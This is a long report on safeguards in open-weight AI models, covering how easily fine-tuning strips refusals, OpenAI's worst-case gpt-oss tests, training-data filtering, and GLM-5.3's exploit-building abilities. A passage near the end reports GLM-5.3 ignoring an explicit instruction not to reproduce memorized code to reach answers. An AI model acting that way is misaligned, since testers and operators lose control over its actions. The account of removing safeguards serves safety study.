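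In its capability tests, CAISI ran the American models without their filters, as in the later test of Kimi K3, but left their safety tuning in place. Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2 (24% in the later joint test with UK AISI). The American models could hardly have scored so well if their safety tuning had made them refuse most exploit work. Without filters, they may refuse such work almost as rarely as GLM-5.2 does, and the filters may account for much of the difference that customers see. If Anthropic published Opus 4.8's weights, attackers might therefore find them more useful than GLM-5.2's.

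Outsiders usually cannot separate the two kinds of protection so neatly. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests agents on biology tasks, counts refusals by a provider's filter separately from refusals by the model. But when the filter blocks a request, the model never responds, so the test cannot show what it would have done. Testers can properly measure a closed model's safety tuning only if its developer switches the filters off.

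Comparing open-weight models from both countries avoids part of this problem. Ubicloud's study found that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also did worse than Opus 4.8, even though Nvidia has plenty of chips. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), from the security company F5, found smaller differences. On its security index, Nemotron scored 94.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 93.2 and MiniMax M3 89.8, compared with 92.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini and 97.6 for Claude Sonnet 5. Both studies come from companies with products to sell, and their rankings depend heavily on the choice of attacks. Still, neither shows a consistent gap between American and Chinese open-weight models.

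### What safety tuning costs

The cost of training R1, like V3's tiny post-training budget, suggests that a lack of chips does not prevent safety tuning. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that training R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000. Repeating the whole run purely for safety would have added only about 5% to the cost of the base model. Chinese researchers later retrained the R1 family to be safer and raised its refusal rate on a Chinese benchmark by about 18%, without a significant loss of reasoning ability.

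These figures don't include the people needed to write dangerous questions, judge the answers and keep looking for new jailbreaks. In biology and security, that work requires specialists. Given what Liang reportedly said about the price of labelling, a shortage of money or experts could limit safety tuning even though a shortage of chips does not.

A chip shortage is more likely to weaken filters than safety tuning, because filters use inference compute every time they check a conversation. DeepSeek has V3 review only the conversations that match a keyword list. It designed this step to be efficient, but a harmful request that contains none of the keywords gets no review. A company with plenty of chips could check every conversation. A chip shortage could therefore explain weaker protection on a Chinese company's website or API, but not weaker safety tuning in the weights it publishes.

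Company policy seems to matter more than compute. *BioTIER* (2026) tested whether 52 models refused high-risk biology requests. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%. But two Claude models that Anthropic released on the same day in May 2025 also differed widely. Claude Opus 4 refused just over 90%, while the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%.

*BioTIER* attributes the differences among Claude models to ASL-3, the stricter protections that Anthropic's risk framework requires for more dangerous models. Anthropic had the same chips and staff for both models, so scarcity probably doesn't explain the gap. ASL-3 includes filters as well as safety tuning, so the comparison is imperfect evidence about weights. But it does show that a well-funded American company can also release a model with weak biology safeguards when its own rules allow it.

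According to The Next Web, Zhipu published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. CAISI notes that the company reported no results of its own for safeguards, agent security or hacking ability. Other developers publish more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an assessment of Beam's risks in biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, including some outside testing. The biology tests compared Beam with 12 open models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. A safety framework can force a company to decide before release which abilities need safeguards, though it does not guarantee good safety tuning.

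### Competition and Chinese rules

Competition gives a developer reasons to do less safety tuning, since testing takes time and refusals can drive away legitimate customers. If Opus 4.7 refused too much for SaferAI to finish a benchmark, it would probably also frustrate security staff protecting their own networks. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A model that refuses less could therefore help a company win customers from Anthropic.

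Publishing the weights may further weaken the incentive for safety tuning. Tuning takes the developer time and may annoy customers, yet a determined attacker can remove it after downloading the model. This would affect any company that publishes weights, however many chips it has. But no developer in these tests has given this as a reason for doing less tuning, and Zhipu evidently thought it worthwhile to make GLM-5.2 refuse openly malicious requests.

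China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse of hacking or biology, Graham Webster of Stanford told TechCrunch, according to The Next Web. DeepSeek's test questions fit this description. Their 28 categories include cults and superstition, threats to national security, and marriage ethics. Cybercrime is one category, with no more questions than marriage ethics, and biological and chemical weapons have no category of their own.

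CAISI found signs of the same priorities in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when testers asked questions in Chinese, and with 7% when they asked in English. Moonshot may have tuned the model to satisfy Chinese rules, but the model could also have picked up these positions in pre-training, because Chinese text on the internet is already heavily censored. The result is therefore only weak evidence about how Moonshot divided its safety work.

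Regulation explains the biology results better than the hacking ones. DeepSeek's filter standards explicitly prohibit help with cybercrime, and GLM-5.2 refused most plainly criminal requests but treated exploit development as ordinary technical work. Zhipu may have overlooked the danger, or it may have decided that the model's value to programmers and defenders was worth the risk.

### Safety research in China

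Just Security argues that Chinese developers neither evaluate their models rigorously nor publish extensive documentation. That criticism is fair for GLM-5.2 but too broad for DeepSeek, whose supplement includes unfavorable results for R1. In DeepSeek's tests across 50 languages, R1 without the filter scored 74% for safety, close to GPT-4o's 75% but below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 88%.

Chinese research institutes also study the risks that American companies emphasise. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses current models in five areas, including hacking and persuasion. In *A Safety Report*, Ma, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, test GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other recent models against attacks that use text and images. Chinese companies could draw on this expertise before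 a release, but they would need to give the researchers early access and be willing to act on the findings.

Moonshot cut back the hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Zhipu has promised safety work on GLM-5.4. Both are still short of chips, but these steps suggest that some companies now pay more attention to dangerous abilities. If independent tests find that these models give less help with attacks, the chip shortage will be an even weaker explanation for the poor safeguards on earlier releases.

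## gpt-oss and filtered training data: can safety tuning survive release?

The safety work that Moonshot and Zhipu have begun will limit misuse only if it lasts after others download the weights. In published tests, however, researchers have removed refusals from many open-weight models, usually at little expense and without making the models much less capable.

In an August 2025 experiment, OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the refusals from its gpt-oss models, so it removed them itself before release and measured how dangerous the result was. In another experiment that month, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and UK AISI kept dangerous biology out of a model's training text so that an attacker would find little to recover.

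### Why refusals are easy to remove

Safety tuning mostly changes how a model responds to certain requests. The knowledge needed to answer them, acquired in pre-training, stays in the weights, so a little more training can undo the safety tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes a 2023 description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

A rough formula separates the two things a developer can try to reduce:

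harmful help = chance that the model answers × quality of its answer

Safety tuning makes a model less likely to answer dangerous requests. If an attacker undoes that effect, the answers may be as good as if the developer had never tuned the model. To make the answers worse, the developer has to teach the model less about dangerous subjects in the first place.

Research from 2023 and 2024 had already found that training on a small number of harmful examples could undo a model's safety tuning, and that training on harmless text could also weaken it. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records might therefore make it less safe without meaning to. Both problems still appear in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Zhipu wrote with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

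Researchers often measure resistance in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a small batch of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers have consistently undone leading safety-tuning methods within dozens of steps. Papers that propose stronger defences often report resistance to thousands of examples or more, but when other researchers attack the same defences, even the best last only several hundred steps. Casper and colleagues add that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

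Most people who want an unrestricted model don't need to know how to make one. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the altered weights for anyone to download. They expect very large models to be harder to alter, because retraining them takes a lot of hardware and expertise. But only one group needs the means and motive to do it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already retrained to disable their safeguards.

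### What attackers lose and what defences cost

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that remove refusals on 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion weights. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because removing refusals would matter less if it also ruined the model. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how willing, specific and convincing they were. After the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74.

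Larger models resisted the attack no better in a preliminary test. A 70-billion-weight Llama model scored 0.93 and an 8-billion-weight one 0.83. A 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.86 and its 8-billion-weight version 0.81. Harmless retraining also raised the scores of the models in the main test, though by less than deliberate attacks did.

Without the 90% condition, one attack cut a Qwen model's knowledge score from 59% to 18%, leaving the model more willing to help but much less able to. Attackers who met the condition sacrificed little of the model's ability in any of the 21 cases.

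Tamper-resistant training is meant to make refusals harder to remove. In one version, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights to make those attacks less effective. The best-known example, TAR (2024), reduced the worst score after an attack from 0.88 to 0.76 on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version, a loss few customers would accept for so little protection. Some of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

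Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models. On two of the models, four of the defences barely changed the average score after malicious attacks. Another two cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to below 10% and still failed to stop the attacks. When the researchers tuned two defences against a much weaker attack, one of them lowered a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but both failed again against the full-strength attacks. Tamper-resistant training might therefore stop a weak attack, but someone who can run a weak attack can usually run a stronger one.

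Unlearning methods, which try to make a finished model forget a subject, have had similar trouble. Tse and colleagues report that these methods tend to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that as few as ten examples on unrelated subjects have been enough to defeat some of the best ones. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers might do better by starting during pre-training, and think there may be a basic limit to what any later treatment can remove.

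These results change how much weight to give the tests of unmodified models. GLM-5.2 refused less than its American rivals, but much of that gap would probably disappear if an attacker retrained them all. Safety tuning still stops some casual misuse, and it matters to people who run the weights unchanged, including businesses whose agents need to resist hijacking. But it is a poor basis for deciding whether a model with dangerous knowledge is safe to publish.

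### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Developers of earlier open-weight models often estimated possible harm by counting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker would modify the model first. They therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it, and kept the altered versions private.

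According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether an attacker could train the larger model, which has 117 billion weights, to reach "High" capability in hacking or in biology and chemistry. In biology, High means a model could give novices enough help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models.

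The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. With little effort, they first trained the model to refuse almost no unsafe requests while preserving its general abilities. They then used OpenAI's training methods to improve its performance in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in hacking.

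The closed comparison model was OpenAI's o3, in a version that did not refuse biology questions. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both fields. The open-weight models were all Chinese: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the biology version of gpt-oss did against them.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
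|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Solving problems with unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About the same on average | About 3–5 points better than R1-0528 |

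The long-answer test shows how refusals can hide a model's dangerous capabilities. The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it declined to answer, but the altered version scored above the researchers' estimate for human experts. The altered version remained below the expert level at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

For hacking, by contrast, removing refusals gained nothing, because the ordinary model had never refused those tests. Further training slightly raised its score on professional-level security challenges, but the gain could have been due to chance, and the score stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise gpt-oss's scores, but none added more than four percentage points.

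OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered models did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues also found that, on most biology tests, some existing open-weight model already did about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. They acknowledged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, but did not think it would significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025.

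### How much the test can establish

OpenAI's researchers did not retrain the Chinese models or give them the same tools. An attacker could have done both, so the comparison underestimates how dangerous those models could become and probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. This strengthens OpenAI's answer to its second question but does not affect its answer to the first, which depends on how close the researchers came to the worst an attacker could achieve.

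OpenAI's tests may have fallen short because they used fairly little training data and did not include training the model on the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also assumed a limited attacker. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods and gave the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. Others could build on that work, but OpenAI's assumptions excluded this possibility.

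METR made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR judged that the company had fully carried out five of the six most urgent. It had only partly addressed the sixth, because it had not published clear criteria for what counts as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it chose them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its account, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Its review is useful evidence about the methods, but outsiders still can't check OpenAI's most important judgement, which was whether the model reached High.

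*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers specify an attacker's skills, money, time and organisation before testing, so that readers can see which dangers a result covers. The paper also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". OpenAI's result is good evidence that one capable team could not easily push gpt-oss past High, but weaker evidence that nobody could.

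Even so, Casper and colleagues knew of no developer of a frontier open-weight model other than OpenAI that had reported this kind of retraining test before release. OpenAI had far more chips than the Chinese developers, and spending a million dollars or more on such an attack would be a large expense for a small company. A cheaper test is possible because removing refusals takes little compute, so a developer could at least remove them before measuring dangerous abilities. Tse and colleagues now recommend testing a model's worst-case abilities before publishing its weights.

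### When each release justifies the next

OpenAI's second question was how much risk gpt-oss would add beyond the baseline of existing models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba (its marginal risk). Those companies had not reported any tests of how dangerous their models could become after retraining. A developer that releases a model without such a test can therefore make the next company's release look safer by comparison. Once OpenAI published gpt-oss, that model became part of the baseline for later releases.

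Like Bengio and colleagues, Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases can add up over a series of releases, and say developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's first question is about absolute risk. If a company refuses to publish any model that an attacker could train to reach High, its own releases can't move open-weight models past that level, however small each increase is.

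For this to work, the limit has to stay fixed and outsiders must be able to check whether a company has kept to it, which is difficult because OpenAI has not published its thresholds. A limit also binds only the company that adopts it. If a competitor published a model above High, OpenAI could truthfully say that releasing a similar model would add little risk, even though its absolute limit would rule out the release. Competitive pressure would be strongest at that point. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the total change in risk across releases, but their framework cannot compel anyone to act on the results.

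In August 2025, both standards favoured publishing gpt-oss, so OpenAI did not have to choose between them. At the time, none of its models could complete a simulated network attack without hints, but Kimi K3 completed one less than a year later. The tests were different, so the scores are not directly comparable, but Kimi K3's result suggests that the same decision would be much harder now.

### Deep Ignorance

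O'Brien and colleagues tried to lower the quality of harmful answers by keeping knowledge of biological threats out of the model. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. Some learned from the original text and others from versions without most of the documents related to biological threats.

The researchers' filter first searched each document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small language model then classified the rest as containing either the unwanted material or only ordinary biology. This second stage used an estimated 0.83% of the compute needed to train the main model. The strictest version of the filter skipped this stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, between 8% and 9% of the total.

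The team measured the effect of filtering with a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless by itself. Choosing the longest answer every time scored 46% without any knowledge of the subject, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a separate version that scored each possible answer without letting the model compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no clear loss on tests of unrelated knowledge and reasoning.

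The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training withstood. Retraining on harmless, unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of chosen subjects.

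A longer attack might still teach the model the filtered knowledge. Each attack ran for about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $70 at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for V3. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a short attack could probably afford a longer one. They think good training text would be the greater obstacle. The research collection they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. But nobody has established how much this would hinder a determined group.

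### When the information is in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary, even though they had not learned the facts in training.

Circuit breaking helped here because it made the models worse at using such information even when it was provided. Combining it with filtering protected against several attacks better than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Open-weight developers have to expect this kind of attack, since anyone with the weights can do both.

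It is less clear how much danger remains. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. But an expert is usually much better than a novice at finding the right paper and noticing what it leaves out. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model trained on the subject might have the same advantage over one that wasn't, but they knew of no direct test in large models. If they are right, filtering would reduce the help a novice gets even when the model can search the web.

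The evidence about filtering from the gpt-oss test is less encouraging. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology from the training text, reusing a filter it had built for GPT-4o, and roughly halved the amount it took from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. They found no clear difference in biology between the two models.

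The amount of data removed may explain this. If a model can learn a fact from a few documents, it could still learn it after a filter removes half of the documents containing it. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred toward removing too much. Their models were also small, trained on much less text than a leading commercial model, and not trained as chatbots or agents. A larger model might learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. Deep Ignorance is therefore strong evidence that filtering can work at a small scale, but it does not establish how strict the filter would need to be for a model the size of Kimi K3.

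### Filtering with few chips

A shortage of chips is a poor reason not to filter. The 0.83% figure should fall as models get larger, because the filter's work depends on the amount of text, whatever the size of the model that later learns from it. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, compared with 6.9 billion in Deep Ignorance. For the same filter, the share of V3's training compute would be about:

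0.83% × 6.9 billion ÷ 37 billion ≈ 0.15%

Actual running time gives a higher estimate. The whole filtering run in Deep Ignorance took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or roughly 2,900 GPU hours. V3's training text was about 27 times as long. At the same speed, filtering it would take about 77,000 GPU hours and cost $155,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price, less than 3% of V3's reported training cost. Much of the run was a word search that does not need AI chips, so a developer could probably do it for less, and could reuse the filtered text for later models.

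Unlike the filter on a hosted service, filtering the training text also doesn't add to the cost of serving users. Its effect stays with the weights wherever people run them.

The more serious problem is that the developer may have to train the model again. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter has failed or has removed too much useful text. A company with plenty of chips could repeat the run more easily than DeepSeek could, though either could try the filter on a small model first. The filter also has to work in every language in the training text, and specialists have to label examples for it. As with safety tuning, a shortage of experts could be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of chips.

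Zhipu has accepted the argument for filtering in principle. Tse and colleagues, who include three Zhipu staff, describe it as one of the most durable defences now available for open weights. But recommending filtering is much easier than giving up part of a training set, especially if competitors keep theirs. Customers who do legitimate biology might also prefer a model trained on unfiltered data.

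### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works when a harmful ability depends on precise facts found in a small share of documents. Much dangerous biology depends on such facts, because a model is unlikely to work out the properties of a particular virus from unrelated text. General tendencies, such as producing abusive text, do not depend on a small set of facts. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had disappointing results, and some of the filtered models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones.

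Hacking probably falls between the two. Some of it depends on specific knowledge, such as how attackers have exploited a certain kind of flaw, and a developer could remove much of that. But a model also needs to read code, work out how a program handles memory, test ideas and correct its mistakes, and it learns these skills from ordinary programming. Removing enough code to prevent this would ruin the model for programmers, who are among the most valuable customers. Casper and colleagues list closely linked offensive and defensive abilities, such as hacking and cybersecurity, as an open problem for filtering.

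OpenAI's experiment supports this view. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, the cause was usually a general weakness as an agent. It misjudged how long commands would take, had trouble with tools or abandoned promising approaches too early. Extra practice on security challenges helped little. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix these weaknesses, and the fixes also make a model better at long attacks, even if its training text contains no new material about hacking.

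An attacker can also supply much of what a filter removes. Software manuals and descriptions of known flaws are public, and a hacking agent can read its target's code if it has access. Deep Ignorance found that filtered models could use biology they were given in the prompt, and a capable programming model would probably be no worse at using technical documents. By contrast, some of the most important knowledge in biology comes from laboratory experience and is hard to find in writing.

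A developer could train a model so that certain abilities sit in separate parts of its weights, then leave those parts out of the published version. Tse and colleagues say that researchers have demonstrated this only at a small scale. It would also be hard to decide which programming abilities to withhold. For now, developers who want to publish strong programming models have turned to other measures, such as the extra hardening that Zhipu promised before releasing GLM-5.3.

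Moonshot reduced the hacking data in Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which could help test whether filtering works for hacking. If it does, K3.1 Pro should be noticeably worse than similar models at developing exploits but just as good at ordinary programming, and the gap in exploit development should last after retraining. If a little retraining closes it, the filtering will have removed much less of the model's hacking ability than it appears.

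## GLM-5.3: a two-week delay before releasing a model that can build exploits

Filtering hacking material out of the training text does little good if a model later learns to hack by practising, which is roughly what happened with Zhipu's GLM-5.3. When Zhipu launched the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing and hardening because GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Customers could use the hosted model immediately, and Zhipu published the weights on 28 August.

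Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before (Baptista and Chen, Reuters). Concordia AI helped Zhipu write its framework for managing open-weight risks, so Wagner had some stake in the decision looking good.

### New skills from an old base model

According to Zhipu's model card, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training. The model has 753 billion weights and uses about 40 billion of them for each token. Training a new base model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, about as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, would take:

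6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Zhipu avoided spending roughly that much again. A company with few chips can't train a new base model every few months, so it has a strong reason to get more out of the one it has.

Post-training can still use a lot of compute, and Zhipu may have spent a much larger share on it than the 0.2% of GPU hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. In reinforcement learning on long programming tasks, chips spend much of their time generating attempts, and chips that finish early may have to wait for the slowest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Zhipu trained on attempts one at a time instead of waiting for a whole batch. SemiAnalysis reports that other improvements to the training system made this work more than 2.3 times as fast.

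Zhipu also saved on staff by having AI agents build practice tasks, since it needed more than its developers could produce. A separate agent graded the answers, and Zhipu used its grades only if the agent accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. This eases the shortage of expensive human examples that Liang Wenfeng described at DeepSeek, at least for tasks that software can check.

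Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Zhipu deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. Zhipu was surprised by how much better the model became at turning them into attacks. The model card is therefore only partly right to call the model's hacking skill "emergent" and say it developed "faster than we expected".

GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June. Another team with enough chips and skill could have tried similar post-training on them, even if Zhipu had never published GLM-5.3.

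### Trusted access and the disclosure ledger

During the two weeks, Zhipu limited the model's most sensitive security functions to selected partners and verified users under what it called "trusted access", according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. A security team may need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. A developer that knows who the team is can let the model build one for them while refusing the same request from a stranger.

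In April, Anthropic had similarly limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release, to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. But Anthropic kept the model's weights private. Zhipu's restrictions could work only until 28 August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3 and run it without permission.

Zhipu also opened a Security Disclosure Ledger, a public record of flaws its models had found. At launch it listed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese universities and security companies, including Tsinghua University and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, took part in the work. It describes more than 1,000 of the flaws as medium-to-high risk, whereas Axios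 says more than 1,000 were critical or high.

The ledger supported Zhipu's argument that GLM-5.3 would help defenders, and it made the company's handling of flaws easier to follow. But the launch figures are for flaws found, and users are safer only once someone has fixed a flaw and they have installed the fix. To help find more flaws, Zhipu let maintainers of open-source projects ask for a GLM model to scan their code, and offered a service called OpenVuln that did the same for code repositories generally.

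Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights.

The licence adds little protection because it closely follows the permissive MIT text, apart from a condition for very large hosting companies. Zhipu also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the ordinary MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Flash's weights as already public while the larger model's were still to come, so the delay apparently did not apply to Flash.

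### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Zhipu's launch announcement most prominently featured CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks built on known flaws. In each task, the model examines a vulnerable program and writes an input meant to trigger the flaw, usually by crashing the program. GLM-5.3 solved 84.5% of the tasks, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The difference is about ten tasks in a single run, which could easily be chance.

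CyberGym scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. Tencent (2026) raised the score of the older GLM-5.1 from 68.7% to 84.0% by giving it better tools and dividing the work among several agents. The security company NSFOCUS reports that its own system scored 93.6% with GLM-5.2 and 95.0% with GLM-5.3. Scores are now so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates good models well.

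A crash is also much less useful to an attacker than a working exploit. According to noze, the CyberGym study collected 759 crashes, and people who checked them confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws.

ExploitBench, the set of V8 flaws that UK AISI and CAISI used to test Kimi K3, is a better measure of what an attacker could do. A model can earn up to 16 points for each flaw, but gets all 16 only if it achieves arbitrary code execution. In Zhipu's tests, GLM-5.3 earned 54.4% of the available points, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Mythos 5.

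The results on ExploitGym, which has 869 tasks in developing attacks, follow the same order. With six hours per task, Mythos 5 completed 247, GLM-5.3 completed 130 and GLM-5.2 completed 39. Kimi K3 completed 70, but Zhipu based the time limit on each model's normal speed, which is 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for K3, so part of GLM-5.3's lead over K3 comes from faster hosting. That speed matters less to an attacker who can wait.

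### What outside testers found

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 first for hacking among the open-weight models it had evaluated, but found it about four months behind the leading American models.

Anthropic's assessment followed on 29 September and was more alarming. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410. The difference is too small to show that Mythos Preview is better. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes a second test on 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects. To succeed, a model had to take full control of which instructions a program would run next. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

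These results put GLM-5.3 close to the model that Anthropic had restricted in April, but Mythos 5 beat it by a wide margin in Zhipu's own tests.

Both of Anthropic's benchmarks use prepared tasks, so a test that one of its researchers ran on a popular browser is in some ways more worrying. GLM-5.3 worked on a local copy of the browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

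In late October, Irregular reported its results from testing GLM-5.3 on CyScenarioBench, the set of multi-stage attacks it had already used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. The model used access to one application to reach internal services, built alternative routes through the network and repaired its own scripts when they failed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the two tests were not identical.

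Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorized during training. A model that has memorized the original program can find a planted flaw by looking for what has changed. This method doesn't work for flaws that were always in the program, so such tests probably overstate how well GLM-5.3 finds previously unknown flaws. The browser experiment is some evidence that it can still find them.

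Irregular expressly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and reached correct answers. This is a separate problem for a company that wants to use the model defensively, because an agent that ignores limits could damage the network it is supposed to protect.

### Why the ExploitBench figures differ

Japan's AI Safety Institute published its ExploitBench results on 30 October. It nearly missed the danger in its first attempt, when GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2. The institute checked the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted anything to the tool that scores the exploits (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

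The institute then changed three settings that affected whether the model was in reasoning mode and whether it could see its earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2 scored 3.37 with the same changes, and Claude Opus 4.8, the institute's comparison model, scored 5.22. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level in eight tasks and achieved arbitrary code execution in seven of them. Opus 4.8 reached that level once, and GLM-5.2 never did.

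Four weeks earlier, after testing GLM-5.2, the institute had concluded that advanced exploit skills had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent.

| Tester | GLM-5.3's result | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 54.4% | Average points, combining what the model achieved across three revisions of each task |
| CAISI | About 61% | Average points, using the best of three attempts |
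| Japan's institute | 52.1% | Average points from a single attempt |
| Anthropic | 12% | Share of attempts that produced a complete exploit |

Anthropic's figure looks much lower because it doesn't count partial progress. The Japanese institute's result of seven complete exploits in 41 attempts (17%) is consistent with Anthropic's figure, since the difference could be due to chance in such a small sample.

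CAISI's figure is the highest partly because it took the best of three attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

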